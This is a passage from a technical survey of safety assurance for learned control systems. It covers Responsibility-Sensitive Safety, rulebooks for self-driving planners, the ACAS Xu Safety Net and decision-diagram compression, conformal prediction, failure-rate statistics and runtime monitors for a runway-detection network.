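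The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes is another induction. The situation has to become dangerous before a collision can happen. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response, so the car either restores a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument then applies the next time the situation becomes dangerous.

The rule also works in heavy traffic. The software calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle, then applies the strictest. This is possible because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, that could conflict with the requirement to brake for the car in front, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

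*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to prove that cars following a mathematical model of driving along a lane do not collide. It then translated the model into Python code for simulation in a way that preserves the proof.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *b*lead and never reverses, and that the rear car responds in time and brakes as hard as specified. These limits form the disturbance set. If the front car in the example could actually brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap would be 45.4 metres, and a car following at 40.4 metres could hit it at about 6 metres a second.

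Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't determine how hard the car in front can brake. A very high value for *b*lead makes the assumption about the front car's braking almost always true, but it means treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the gap would then have to be 65.4 metres, which would disrupt normal traffic. They want regulators to set the values, since these determine what one driver may assume about another. In 2022, IEEE, an engineering standards body, published a standard on such assumptions, with contributions from NVIDIA.

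*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) adds that RSS needs correct measurements as well as correct physics. In the example, if the car overestimates the speed of the vehicle in front by 10%, it will calculate a gap 5 metres too short.

A change in road conditions can also put a car in danger even if everyone has followed the rules. Suppose both cars drive from a dry road onto a wet one that halves their braking. The safe gap grows from 40.4 to 70.5 metres, so a rear car that was keeping the dry-road gap is now far too close. Always keeping the wet-road gap would be needlessly cautious on dry roads. The paper suggests dividing the operational design domain into segments and treating a change in conditions as a transition between them. The car still has to recognise the transition early enough to widen its gap.

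Researchers have since extended the model. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites work on swerving and on uncertain perception. All of these extensions still require someone to choose limits for other people's behaviour.

### Turning traffic law into logic

A following distance is a single inequality, but many traffic rules concern what may happen over time. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as G, "at every step from now on", and X, "at the next step". A simplified red-light rule could read

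G( red ∧ before\_line → X before\_line ).

Under this formula, a car that is before the stop line when the light is red must still be before the line at the next step. A program can test a planned trajectory against the formula one step at a time. The test needs a predicted state of the light for each step and an accurate position for the line.

The law also has exceptions. The formula needs another condition to cover a police officer waving the car through, and the perception system has to recognise the gesture. Some terms, such as "reasonable care", can't be translated directly into a formula, so engineers first have to agree on a number, as they do for following distance in RSS.

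Another approach uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) applies it to RSS, which it interprets as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. The original RSS paper gives equations of motion but doesn't state its rules in a form that lets someone derive their logical consequences. The deontic version makes this possible, and its conclusions don't depend on how a particular car moves. It covers only RSS, not traffic law in general.

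A logical formula is normally either satisfied or violated. A car that stops ten centimetres past the line violates the red-light rule just as much as one that crosses the junction at full speed. If a car can no longer stop before the line, the formula gives its planner no reason to brake.

### When every plan breaks a rule

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) measure how badly a plan breaks each rule. They developed the method for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

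Designers must decide how to measure a violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the greatest excess. Suppose one plan exceeds the limit for four seconds and peaks at 50 km/h, and another exceeds it for three seconds and peaks at 60 km/h. The second plan is better if only time counts (3 against 4), but the first is better if time is multiplied by the greatest excess (20 against 45).

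The planner considers outcome *x* at least as good as *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. If the rules form a single ranking, the planner compares the outcomes on the highest rule first and uses a lower rule only if they tie on every rule above it.

In their main example, an obstacle partly blocks the lane, and the car has four possible plans:

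| Plan | Obstacle blocks the path | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| B | no | no | yes | second shortest |
| C | no | yes | no | second longest |
| D | no | yes | no | longest |

Every plan breaks at least one rule. Censi and colleagues give the rule against a blocked path the highest priority, which puts plan A last. Path length has the lowest priority, and it makes C better than D. The choice between B and C depends on how the designer ranks the other two rules, staying in the lane and clearance. If staying in the lane ranks higher, the car takes plan B and squeezes past the obstacle. If clearance ranks higher, it takes plan C and crosses the lane boundary. The designer can also leave them unranked, and the planner may then choose either plan.

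A strict ranking can produce odd results. Suppose plan B passes 60 centimetres too close to the obstacle, while plan C crosses the lane boundary by only 10 centimetres. If the lane rule ranks higher, the car still chooses B, because no amount of clearance can make up for even a slight crossing. To avoid this, a designer can give the two rules equal rank and add their violations together. C then wins because its total is 10 centimetres and B's is 60, but C would lose if it had to cross by 80. With equal ranking, someone has to decide how many centimetres of crossing count the same as one centimetre of lost clearance.

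Rulebooks are fairly easy to extend. Censi and colleagues prove that a designer can rank two previously unranked rules, combine rules of equal rank or add a new rule at the bottom without reversing any strict preference the rulebook already expresses. A company could therefore start with an international rulebook and refine it for each country. The guarantee doesn't cover adding a rule higher up. The designer can also use local driving data to learn details such as the minimum clearance. Censi and colleagues argue that this can't compromise safety, even if the data are malicious, as long as the safety rules stay at the top. The ranking does keep the safety rules ahead of the learned ones, but a safety rule can still fail if a network gives it the wrong position for a pedestrian.

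The hardest cases are unavoidable collisions. In one example, the car can hit an obstacle in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Aurora has a similar rule against avoiding one collision by causing another. But under a strict ranking by fault alone, a light scrape that is the car's fault counts as worse than a deadly crash that somebody else causes. A designer could prevent this by ranking a rule about harm above the rules about fault. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring harm by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

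According to Teslarati, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy calls everyday conflicts of this kind "mini-trolley problems" and would rather have the network learn such priorities. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set them after public debate. Learning has an advantage in cases such as Elluswamy's puddle. For collisions and traffic law, written priorities seem better, because people can read them, object to them and change them without retraining a network.

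### What the rules add in practice

There is little direct evidence of how many collisions or violations a rule layer prevents. The closest evidence comes from the Mosaic simulation, where part of the drop in at-fault collisions came from a stricter check and harder braking. None of the companies described here appears to have published crash rates for the same software with and without its rules.

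*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) measured the delay in switching planners for a car whose planning runs on a remote computer. When RSS detects danger, a planner in the car takes over. Starting this planner from an inactive state took 96 milliseconds on average, in three scenarios that each triggered the rules ten times. Keeping it running slowly in the background made the switch significantly faster. In the following-distance example, adding 96 milliseconds to the response time lengthens the safe gap by about 3 metres.

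Companies with large simulators could measure how the rule layer affects collisions by running the same scenarios with it on and off. They would need to count the crashes the rules cause as well as those they prevent.

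## How can a neural network be made to match its specification exactly?

For aircraft collision avoidance, engineers can write the specification as a complete table that gives the correct advisory for every situation on a grid. They can then compare a neural network with the table, entry by entry, and correct the network wherever the two disagree. By contrast, a self-driving car's rules exclude bad plans but rarely single out one correct plan.

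### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X is a family of systems that detect possible mid-air collisions and advise how to avoid them. Its developers intend it to replace TCAS II, which often raises false alarms. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns.

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. Its inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second, the system chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no action required), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second).

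The designers calculate the choices in advance by treating the encounter as a Markov decision process, with costs in place of rewards. The expected cost of advisory *a* in state *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), summed over all next states *s*′.

Here *c* is the immediate cost, which is high for a near collision and low for an unnecessary alert. The sum adds the expected cost of what follows, assuming the system chooses the lowest-cost advisory from then on. In flight, the software only has to look up the current state and issue the advisory with the lowest cost.

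The tables are large because they cover every combination of input values. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid with 10 values for time, 41 for distance, 39 for each of two angles and 12 for each of two speeds, which makes nearly 90 million states. Each of the five previous advisories has its own table, which takes up 944 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory needed at 4 GiB (about 4.3 GB) or more, even after designers thinned out the original grid by a factor of about 180. A current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory.

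### Compression with errors

A neural network can approximate such a table with far fewer numbers. The most studied set has 45 networks, one for each pairing of a previous advisory with one of nine values of the time. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and networks totalling about 0.5 MB replace each 944 MB table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that compressed versions performed as well as the original table in simulation.

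Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table state by state. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of the states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it requires a turn.

A high overall accuracy can hide frequent errors in the states that need a turn. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of states need no turn, and that a network is right in 97% of those and 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but it gives the wrong advisory in 40% of the states that need a turn. Many of these errors may do little harm, such as a weak left turn instead of a strong one, and the system can correct itself a second later. That may be why they didn't show up in the simulations. But a designer who has to justify every advisory can't rely on errors being harmless or corrected later.

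### The Safety Net

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the networks and adding a small table of their mistakes. This arrangement is now called a Safety Net. Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, developed a general data format for it at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and the DLR team's 2026 study includes the first public implementation. It works as follows:

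1. Engineers train the networks on the complete table.
2. They run the networks on every grid state and compare each result with the table.
3. They store every state where the two disagree, along with the correct advisory.
4. In flight, the software rounds the current state to the nearest grid state and looks for it among the stored exceptions. If it is there, the software issues the stored advisory. Otherwise it uses the network's.

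In symbols, let *T*(*x*) be the table's advisory for grid state *x*, *N*(*x*) the network's advisory and *E* the set of states where they differ. The combined system gives

*H*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) if *x* is in *E*, and *N*(*x*) otherwise.

Outside *E* the network agrees with the table by definition, so *H*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) for every grid state. This holds however bad the network is, though a worse network needs a longer list of exceptions, which makes the system larger.

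In ordinary machine learning, engineers usually hold back some data to test whether a network works on new cases. Here there are no new cases on the grid, so the DLR team trained and tested the network on the same complete table, with the aim of making it memorise the table.

### What the DLR study found

Christensen and colleagues used two simplified, open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. Julian and Kochenderfer had introduced both in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). HCAS advises turns, with both aircraft flying at a fixed 200 feet a second. VCAS has nine advisories for climbing and descending.

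The team tested networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers of 25 to 200 neurons, using three activation functions, which determine how a neuron responds to its input, and two training targets. They trained each combination five times, and networks with 3 to 5 layers of about 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Networks using the simplest activation function, ReLU, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, made fewer errors than those using the two newer functions. Training networks only to pick the best advisory, instead of to predict the cost of each one, reduced the typical number of exceptions at least tenfold in the smaller networks.

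The final systems had these sizes (1 MiB is about 1.05 MB):

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid states | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

These percentages correspond to roughly 7,500 exceptions for HCAS and 800,000 for VCAS. The VCAS figure is surprising because, in the comparison of architectures, the typical VCAS network had a much lower error rate than the typical HCAS network. A few poor networks among the nine may have made the average worse. If so, choosing a separate architecture for each network could save a lot of memory, as Christensen and colleagues suggest.

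A difficulty specific to HCAS is that bearings of −180 and 180 degrees are the same direction but enter the network as numbers at opposite ends of the scale. The team suspects that this causes many of the HCAS errors and proposes replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which have no such jump.

The HCAS system is almost three orders of magnitude smaller than the 4 GiB needed for ACAS X, and the VCAS system is slightly more than one order of magnitude smaller. This comparison overstates the reductions because HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than ACAS X. Their own tables would take up about 41 and 1,250 MiB with every cost stored as a four-byte number, so the real reductions are about ninefold for HCAS and sixfold for VCAS.

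Even those figures make the method look better than it is, because the Safety Nets no longer contain the costs. A plain list storing only the best advisory, at one byte per state, would take up about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, which is less than the corresponding Safety Net in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the exceptions would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. That is smaller than the plain list but larger than a list that packs two advisories into each byte. The study is good evidence that the method reproduces a table exactly, but it doesn't show that a network is needed to save memory.

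The size of a full-scale system is also hard to predict. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range of ACAS Xu on a comparable grid, which would be much finer than that of the existing ACAS Xu tables, would take about 1.2 billion states for each network, against 53,792 in HCAS. If the error rate stayed at 0.35%, each network would have about 4 million exceptions. In the team's compact format, which takes 13 bytes per exception, the exceptions for 40 networks would take up over 2 GB. The true figure could be much higher, because a more complicated table is harder to learn.

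Speed is less of a problem. Computing an advisory on a workstation processor took 20 microseconds on average for HCAS and 46 for VCAS, and the system has a full second. Certification would need the worst-case time on the aircraft's own hardware. But Boniol and colleagues ran the older ACAS Xu networks on small embedded boards, and the slowest result took only 16 milliseconds.

### Between the grid points

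An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, so Damour and colleagues checked continuous regions. They fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet a second, assumed that vertical separation was already lost, and divided the remaining space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes with grid points at their corners. For each box, verification programs worked out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it. A box passed if the table gave each of those advisories at one or more of its corners. Boxes that failed, or that the programs couldn't decide, went into the Safety Net.

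The check is strict where all the corners of a box agree, but if the advisory is a left turn at some corners and a right turn at others, the network may give either one anywhere in the box. Before correction, the two networks the team selected agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time.

The DLR team checked all the time values and both systems, but only at the grid points. Between those points, a network could in principle give any advisory. Rounding inputs to the nearest grid point in flight removes this risk, because the network then receives only inputs that the engineers have tested. Whether the advisory for that grid point suits the aircraft's actual position remains an open question.

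The HCAS grid has a bearing every 9 degrees, so rounding can shift the intruder's apparent direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 21,000 feet, that moves its apparent position sideways by about 1,650 feet, more than three times the 500-foot separation that counts as a near mid-air collision. The error shrinks as the aircraft approach each other, and the system chooses again every second, but the point-by-point check doesn't show that this is enough to offset the rounding.

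According to Christensen and colleagues, the original table-based systems instead interpolate, which means that they blend the costs of neighbouring grid points. This can lead to a different choice, as an example with invented costs shows:

| | Strong left | Strong right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid point A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Grid point B | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Halfway, interpolated | 5 | 5 | 4 |

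Interpolation selects "clear of conflict" halfway between A and B, even though it isn't the best choice at either point. A system that rounds would command a strong turn one way or the other. Christensen and colleagues describe rounding as a deliberate departure from the original design and leave a guarantee over continuous intervals to future work.

### What the match is worth for certification

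The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper with objectives for machine learning in aircraft. Christensen and colleagues argue that a Safety Net fully or partly meets eleven of them. Three matter most:

| EASA objective | What the developer must provide | The Safety Net's answer |
|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | a numerical limit on errors with new inputs | zero errors on the grid |
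| LM-10 | a check of the trained model against its requirements | a comparison with the table at every grid state |
| IMP-11 | the same check for the model built into the system | the same comparison for the integrated system |

The argument is strongest for LM-04, because statistical limits on a network's errors are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. An exhaustive comparison removes the need to estimate those errors. EASA's proposed revision of June 2026 splits LM-04 into a limit predicted in advance and one confirmed afterwards. The team says the Safety Net meets only the second.

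The comparison for IMP-11 should run on the version that will fly. Two computers can round numbers slightly differently, and where two advisories score almost equally, the difference could change the network's choice and create an exception that nobody has stored. The case for robustness in adverse conditions, another of the eleven, is weaker. Range checks can detect inputs outside the grid, but if a faulty sensor reports a plausible wrong position, the system will give the correct advisory for the reported position rather than the real one.

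The mapping is the developers' own reading of the objectives, not an approval. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets the objectives but doesn't specify which tools or methods developers should use to meet them.

### Exact compression without a network

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables exactly without any learned component. They used binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no tests on the binary digits of the state. The software stores identical parts of a chart only once, which saves a lot of memory because large regions of the table have the same advisory. The chart's size also depends on the order of the tests, and for one table a better order cut it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

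Each 944 MB table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB and still gave the same advisory in every grid state. On the slowest board tested, the diagram took 7 microseconds on average, compared with 514 for the networks. For ACAS Xu with a single intruder, the diagram looks better than a Safety Net.

The diagrams store only the best advisory. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu has to combine the costs from each encounter, which the diagrams no longer contain. The DLR team's Safety Nets have the same limitation, since their networks learned only which advisory is best.

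Both methods also need a complete table to start from, which rules them out for most perception tasks. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many to list the correct answer for each.

### Is the table right?

A system that matches the table exactly also reproduces any mistakes in it. The table minimises expected cost, so its advisory is not necessarily a robust action in the worst-case sense. The table also depends on the designers' model of how aircraft move and on the costs they chose.

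Checking the advisories against simple properties can reveal mistakes. In 2017, researchers introduced Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, and used it to prove properties of the early ACAS Xu networks. One of the ten properties requires the network to advise a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. For most properties, the proofs covered only some of the 45 networks.

Boniol and colleagues checked the same ten properties on the tables. Six held wherever they applied, including the one about an intruder ahead. The other four failed for at least one previous advisory, and each failure was a real entry in the table. Some of these failures may lie outside the cases that the Reluplex proofs covered, so they may not all show a conflict between the networks and the table. A Safety Net would copy the table, so somebody still has to decide whether the table or the property is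 wrong for each failure.

A sequence of advisories can lead to a near collision even if each one looks sensible. Bak and Tran examined whole encounters in which the 45 networks steered the aircraft, assuming perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. They worked backwards from near collisions to see whether any could occur, and found the first examples within a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from a weak left to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the bearing jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

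Random testing would rarely have found such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when vertical separation was already lost, and fewer than one per 15 million when it was still shrinking. They tested the networks, not the original table, so some of these failures may be compression errors that a Safety Net would remove. In others, the aircraft was probably too slow to escape a fast intruder once it came within range, so matching the table would not help.

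They also proved that a version with rounded inputs avoids near collisions if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet a second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved networks of the HCAS and VCAS type safe if the aircraft's movements stay within certain bounds. Looser bounds allowed potentially unsafe encounters. One of their remedies was to lower the penalty for an alert, so that the system alerts more readily.

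## What must be measured before the output can be guaranteed?

Julian and Kochenderfer's proofs can't show that a real aircraft stays within the bounds they assume. Someone has to measure how it responds to commands. Guarantees for shields and supervisors depend on measurements in the same way. For a hybrid, six quantities matter most:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What can go wrong without it |
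|---|---|---|
| Sensing error | Compare the sensor readings with a more accurate reference, in all the conditions of the operational design domain | The system takes a safe action for the wrong state |
| Gap between the model and the real dynamics | Predict each next state and compare it with the recorded one | The safe set includes states from which the machine can't recover |
| Worst-case computing and reaction time | Time the whole chain from sensor to brakes, on the machine's own hardware and under full load | A correct command arrives too late |
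| The supervisor's missed detections and false alarms | Label a sample of its decisions as right or wrong | Unsafe actions get through, or needless stops make the machine useless |
| How often the fallback succeeds | Trigger it on purpose from many states and count the recoveries | The supervisor switches in time, but the machine fails anyway |
| Coverage of the operational design domain | Divide the domain into combinations of conditions and count the tests in each | The results hold only for the conditions that dominate the tests |

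For the first three quantities, the proofs need the largest error or delay, not the average. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) measures the delay for a controller in which a learned model ranks possible actions and a rule-based shield removes the unsafe ones. On a computer of the kind a robot carries, the median decision took 590 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took more than 870. At that pace, a delay of more than 870 milliseconds occurs about once a minute, and the maximum is longer still. The team therefore keeps the ranking out of the safety-critical path. The shield takes 14 milliseconds, but a guarantee would need its maximum too.

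Sensing errors do most harm where a small change in the input changes the decision. In *Assessing robustness in data-driven modeling of cyber-physical systems*, Schmidt, Plambeck and Fey (2025) look for these regions by slightly disturbing the test data and analysing how a learned model's output changes. In a temperature control system, they found them near the boundaries between decisions. Engineers could use a map of these regions to decide where a sensor has to be most accurate.

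A large dataset can still cover the operational design domain badly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Only 64% of its 12,212 synthetic training images lay within the positions and angles that the domain allows. The team couldn't check the weather or lighting, because the dataset doesn't record either.

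### The safety margin as a number

A test that records only pass or fail hides how close the machine came to failing. The safety margin measures this. Let *h*(*x*ₖ) be the distance from a violation at step *k*, positive if the state is acceptable and negative if it isn't. If the specification must hold at every step, the margin of the whole run is its worst moment:

*ρ* = min over *k* of *h*(*x*ₖ).

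Suppose a robot has to stay at least 2 metres from people, and its closest approaches in three runs are 5, 2.1 and 1.4 metres. The margins are 3, 0.1 and −0.6 metres. The first two runs pass, but if the position measurements can be wrong by half a metre, the second may have been a violation. We can be certain a run passed only if its margin is larger than the measurement error.

The same idea works for rules in temporal logic. If two requirements must both hold, the combined margin is the smaller of their margins. If either is enough, it is the larger. The designer must first put the margins on a common scale, because 1 metre of clearance can't be compared directly with 1 kilometre an hour below the speed limit.

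For a car, the control barrier function from the braking example (distance minus stopping distance) is a better choice of *h* than distance alone, because it accounts for speed.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers rarely know the largest error a neural network can make. Conformal prediction gives them a bound that holds with a chosen probability, however the network works inside. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use in autonomous systems. The basic procedure is short:

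1. Collect *K* cases that played no part in training the network, and calculate its error in each.
2. Choose an acceptable probability *δ* that the bound fails.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take number *p* = (*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up. That error is the bound *C*.

Suppose a car predicts where pedestrians will be in two seconds, and engineers have 199 recorded errors. For *δ* = 5%, *p* is 190. If the 190th smallest error is 1.2 metres, the next prediction will be within 1.2 metres of the pedestrian's actual position with at least 95% probability, and the planner can keep that much extra distance.

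If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls among the lowest 190 is 190 in 200. This proof works without a formula for the errors because it assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

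The method also works for safety margins. If engineers record the margins from 99 independent runs, the next run has at most a 1% chance of being the worst of the hundred, so there is at least a 99% chance that its margin will be no smaller than the smallest recorded.

*Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) applies the method to the gap between a learned model and the real dynamics. It bounds how far a controlled machine strays from its intended path because of model error, and includes tests on hardware.

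The bound is finite only if the number of calibration cases, *K*, is at least (1 − *δ*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the accepted risk. A 5% risk therefore needs only 19 cases, but a risk of 10⁻⁸ needs about 100 million. The guaranteed probability is also an average over all conditions. If 90% of the driving is in dry weather and the rest is in rain, a bound that holds 98% of the time in dry weather and 68% in rain still meets a 95% target. A guarantee specific to rain requires calibration data from rain.

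Consecutive predictions from one run are not exchangeable with predictions from other runs, because a pedestrian who is hard to predict now will probably be hard to predict a tenth of a second later. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole run as one case and uses its largest scaled error over all moments and all other road users. The resulting bound covers the entire run at once, but each run counts as only one of the *K* cases.

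The most serious problem is a change in the environment. Errors from quiet streets don't bound the errors in a crowd. Rahaman and colleagues enlarge the bound to allow for this:

*C*robust = *C* + Δ(*r*),

where *r* limits how far the new distribution of errors may differ from the old one. To keep the correction small, they measure something observable, such as traffic density, and use a generative model to produce synthetic calibration data for that density. In simulation, their planner stayed safe under several kinds of change, while an earlier conformal planner had more violations. The designer still has to choose *r*, and the guarantee fails if the real change is larger.

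The controller itself can also cause the change. A car that starts to leave wider gaps may prompt other drivers to cut in more often, which makes the calibration data out of date. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) deals with this by calibrating the bound, running the controller with it, collecting new data and repeating the cycle. The paper gives conditions under which the bounds converge. These require that a small change in the bounds causes only a limited change in behaviour.

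### How many failure-free hours are enough?

Conformal prediction suits risks of a few per cent. For rarer failures, engineers usually count hours. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

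To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails at most once per 10 million hours, a company therefore needs 30 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would take almost three and a half years. Waymo's 220 million miles amount to about 8.8 million hours at 25 miles an hour. Even if those hours had included no relevant failure, Waymo could claim only that its cars fail at most once per 2.9 million hours.

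One failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the 30 million hours become 47 million. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that a sceptical assessor could demand far more. In its example, the assessor starts 90% confident that a car's safety monitor makes at most about one error in 9 billion decisions. The monitor then makes roughly 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one error. If the assessor knows only that an error occurred, about 10 billion more correct decisions restore the lost confidence. If the assessor also knows whether the error was a false alarm or a missed danger, it takes about 10 trillion. At ten decisions a second, the first takes about 280,000 hours and the second about 280 million.

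Knowing more makes the assessor less confident here because Salako and Muhammad calculate the most sceptical conclusion consistent with the assessor's starting beliefs. A sceptic can suppose that a good monitor would almost never make this kind of error, so a single one is strong evidence of a bad monitor. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes this kind of error, no number of correct decisions is enough. The figures are illustrative and deliberately pessimistic, but they give companies a good reason to record the type of each failure as well as the total.

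The strength of the evidence also depends on whether the machine's decisions are independent. Thousands of clean hours in one dry summer are weaker evidence than the same number spread over all seasons. In Salako and Muhammad's model, if an assessor doubts that decisions are independent, the confidence guaranteed by a clean record rises at first but eventually falls, because a very long clean run could mean that conditions stayed easy. A major software update changes the system under test, so the earlier hours no longer count in full.

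### Multiplying two failure rates

A hybrid seems to offer a way around these enormous numbers. Suppose the learned component proposes an unsafe action once per 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of these proposals. If the two fail independently, an unsafe action gets through at a rate of

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour,

or once per 10 million hours.

Engineers save test time only if they can produce unsafe proposals on purpose, for instance in a simulator, and these have to resemble the real ones. By the same rule of three, showing that the monitor misses at most 1 in 10,000 unsafe proposals takes 30,000 of them without a miss. The learned component makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours, so waiting for 30,000 would take 30 million hours, the same as before.

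The multiplication also fails if both parts share a camera, because glare can then make both fail at once (a common-cause failure). If the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the unsafe proposals instead of 1 in 10,000, an unsafe action gets through once per 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. If only a tenth of the unsafe proposals come from camera faults, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those and 1 in 10,000 of the rest, an unsafe action gets through about once per 920,000 hours, which is still about 11 times as often as with no shared faults. The monitor's miss rate must therefore be measured in the cases where the learned component is wrong, rather than across all cases.

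The fallback needs its own place in the calculation. If *λ* is the rate of unsafe proposals, *m* the monitor's miss rate and *s* the share of interventions in which the fallback fails, the total is

failures per hour = *λ* [ *m* + (1 − *m*) *s* ].

With the original monitor and a fallback that fails once in 100 interventions, the system would fail about once per 100,000 hours. Almost all of these failures come from the fallback, so a better monitor would hardly help. The fallback was also the weak point of Tsai and Hariri's mission-level supervisor.

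### Counting misses and false alarms

Measuring a monitor's errors is hard because an intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor lets the car continue and the car crashes, the monitor was wrong, but if it brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can reconstruct the other outcome from data recorded before the intervention, often by simulating what the car and other road users would have done, in which case the answer depends on the simulation.

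The monitor's miss rate also depends on which decisions are counted. In Salako and Muhammad's example log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor misses two dangers and raises two false alarms. If only 100 of those decisions called for an intervention, the two misses are 0.004% of all decisions but 2% of the dangers.

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all images. The safety gain covers images where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects its output. The residual hazard covers images where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. The availability cost covers images where the network is right but the monitor rejects its output. They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic landing images. The first uses rules to check whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain, the second checks for images unlike the training data, and the third checks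 for unusual signals inside the network.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operational design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Unusual images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Unusual network signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors remove 48% of the errors, roughly halving the residual hazard, but they also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors. Among the images that the monitors accept, the network is wrong 17.7% of the time, down from 20.2%. The monitor of network signals alone lowers this error rate to 18.1%, while reducing availability about a fifth as much. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

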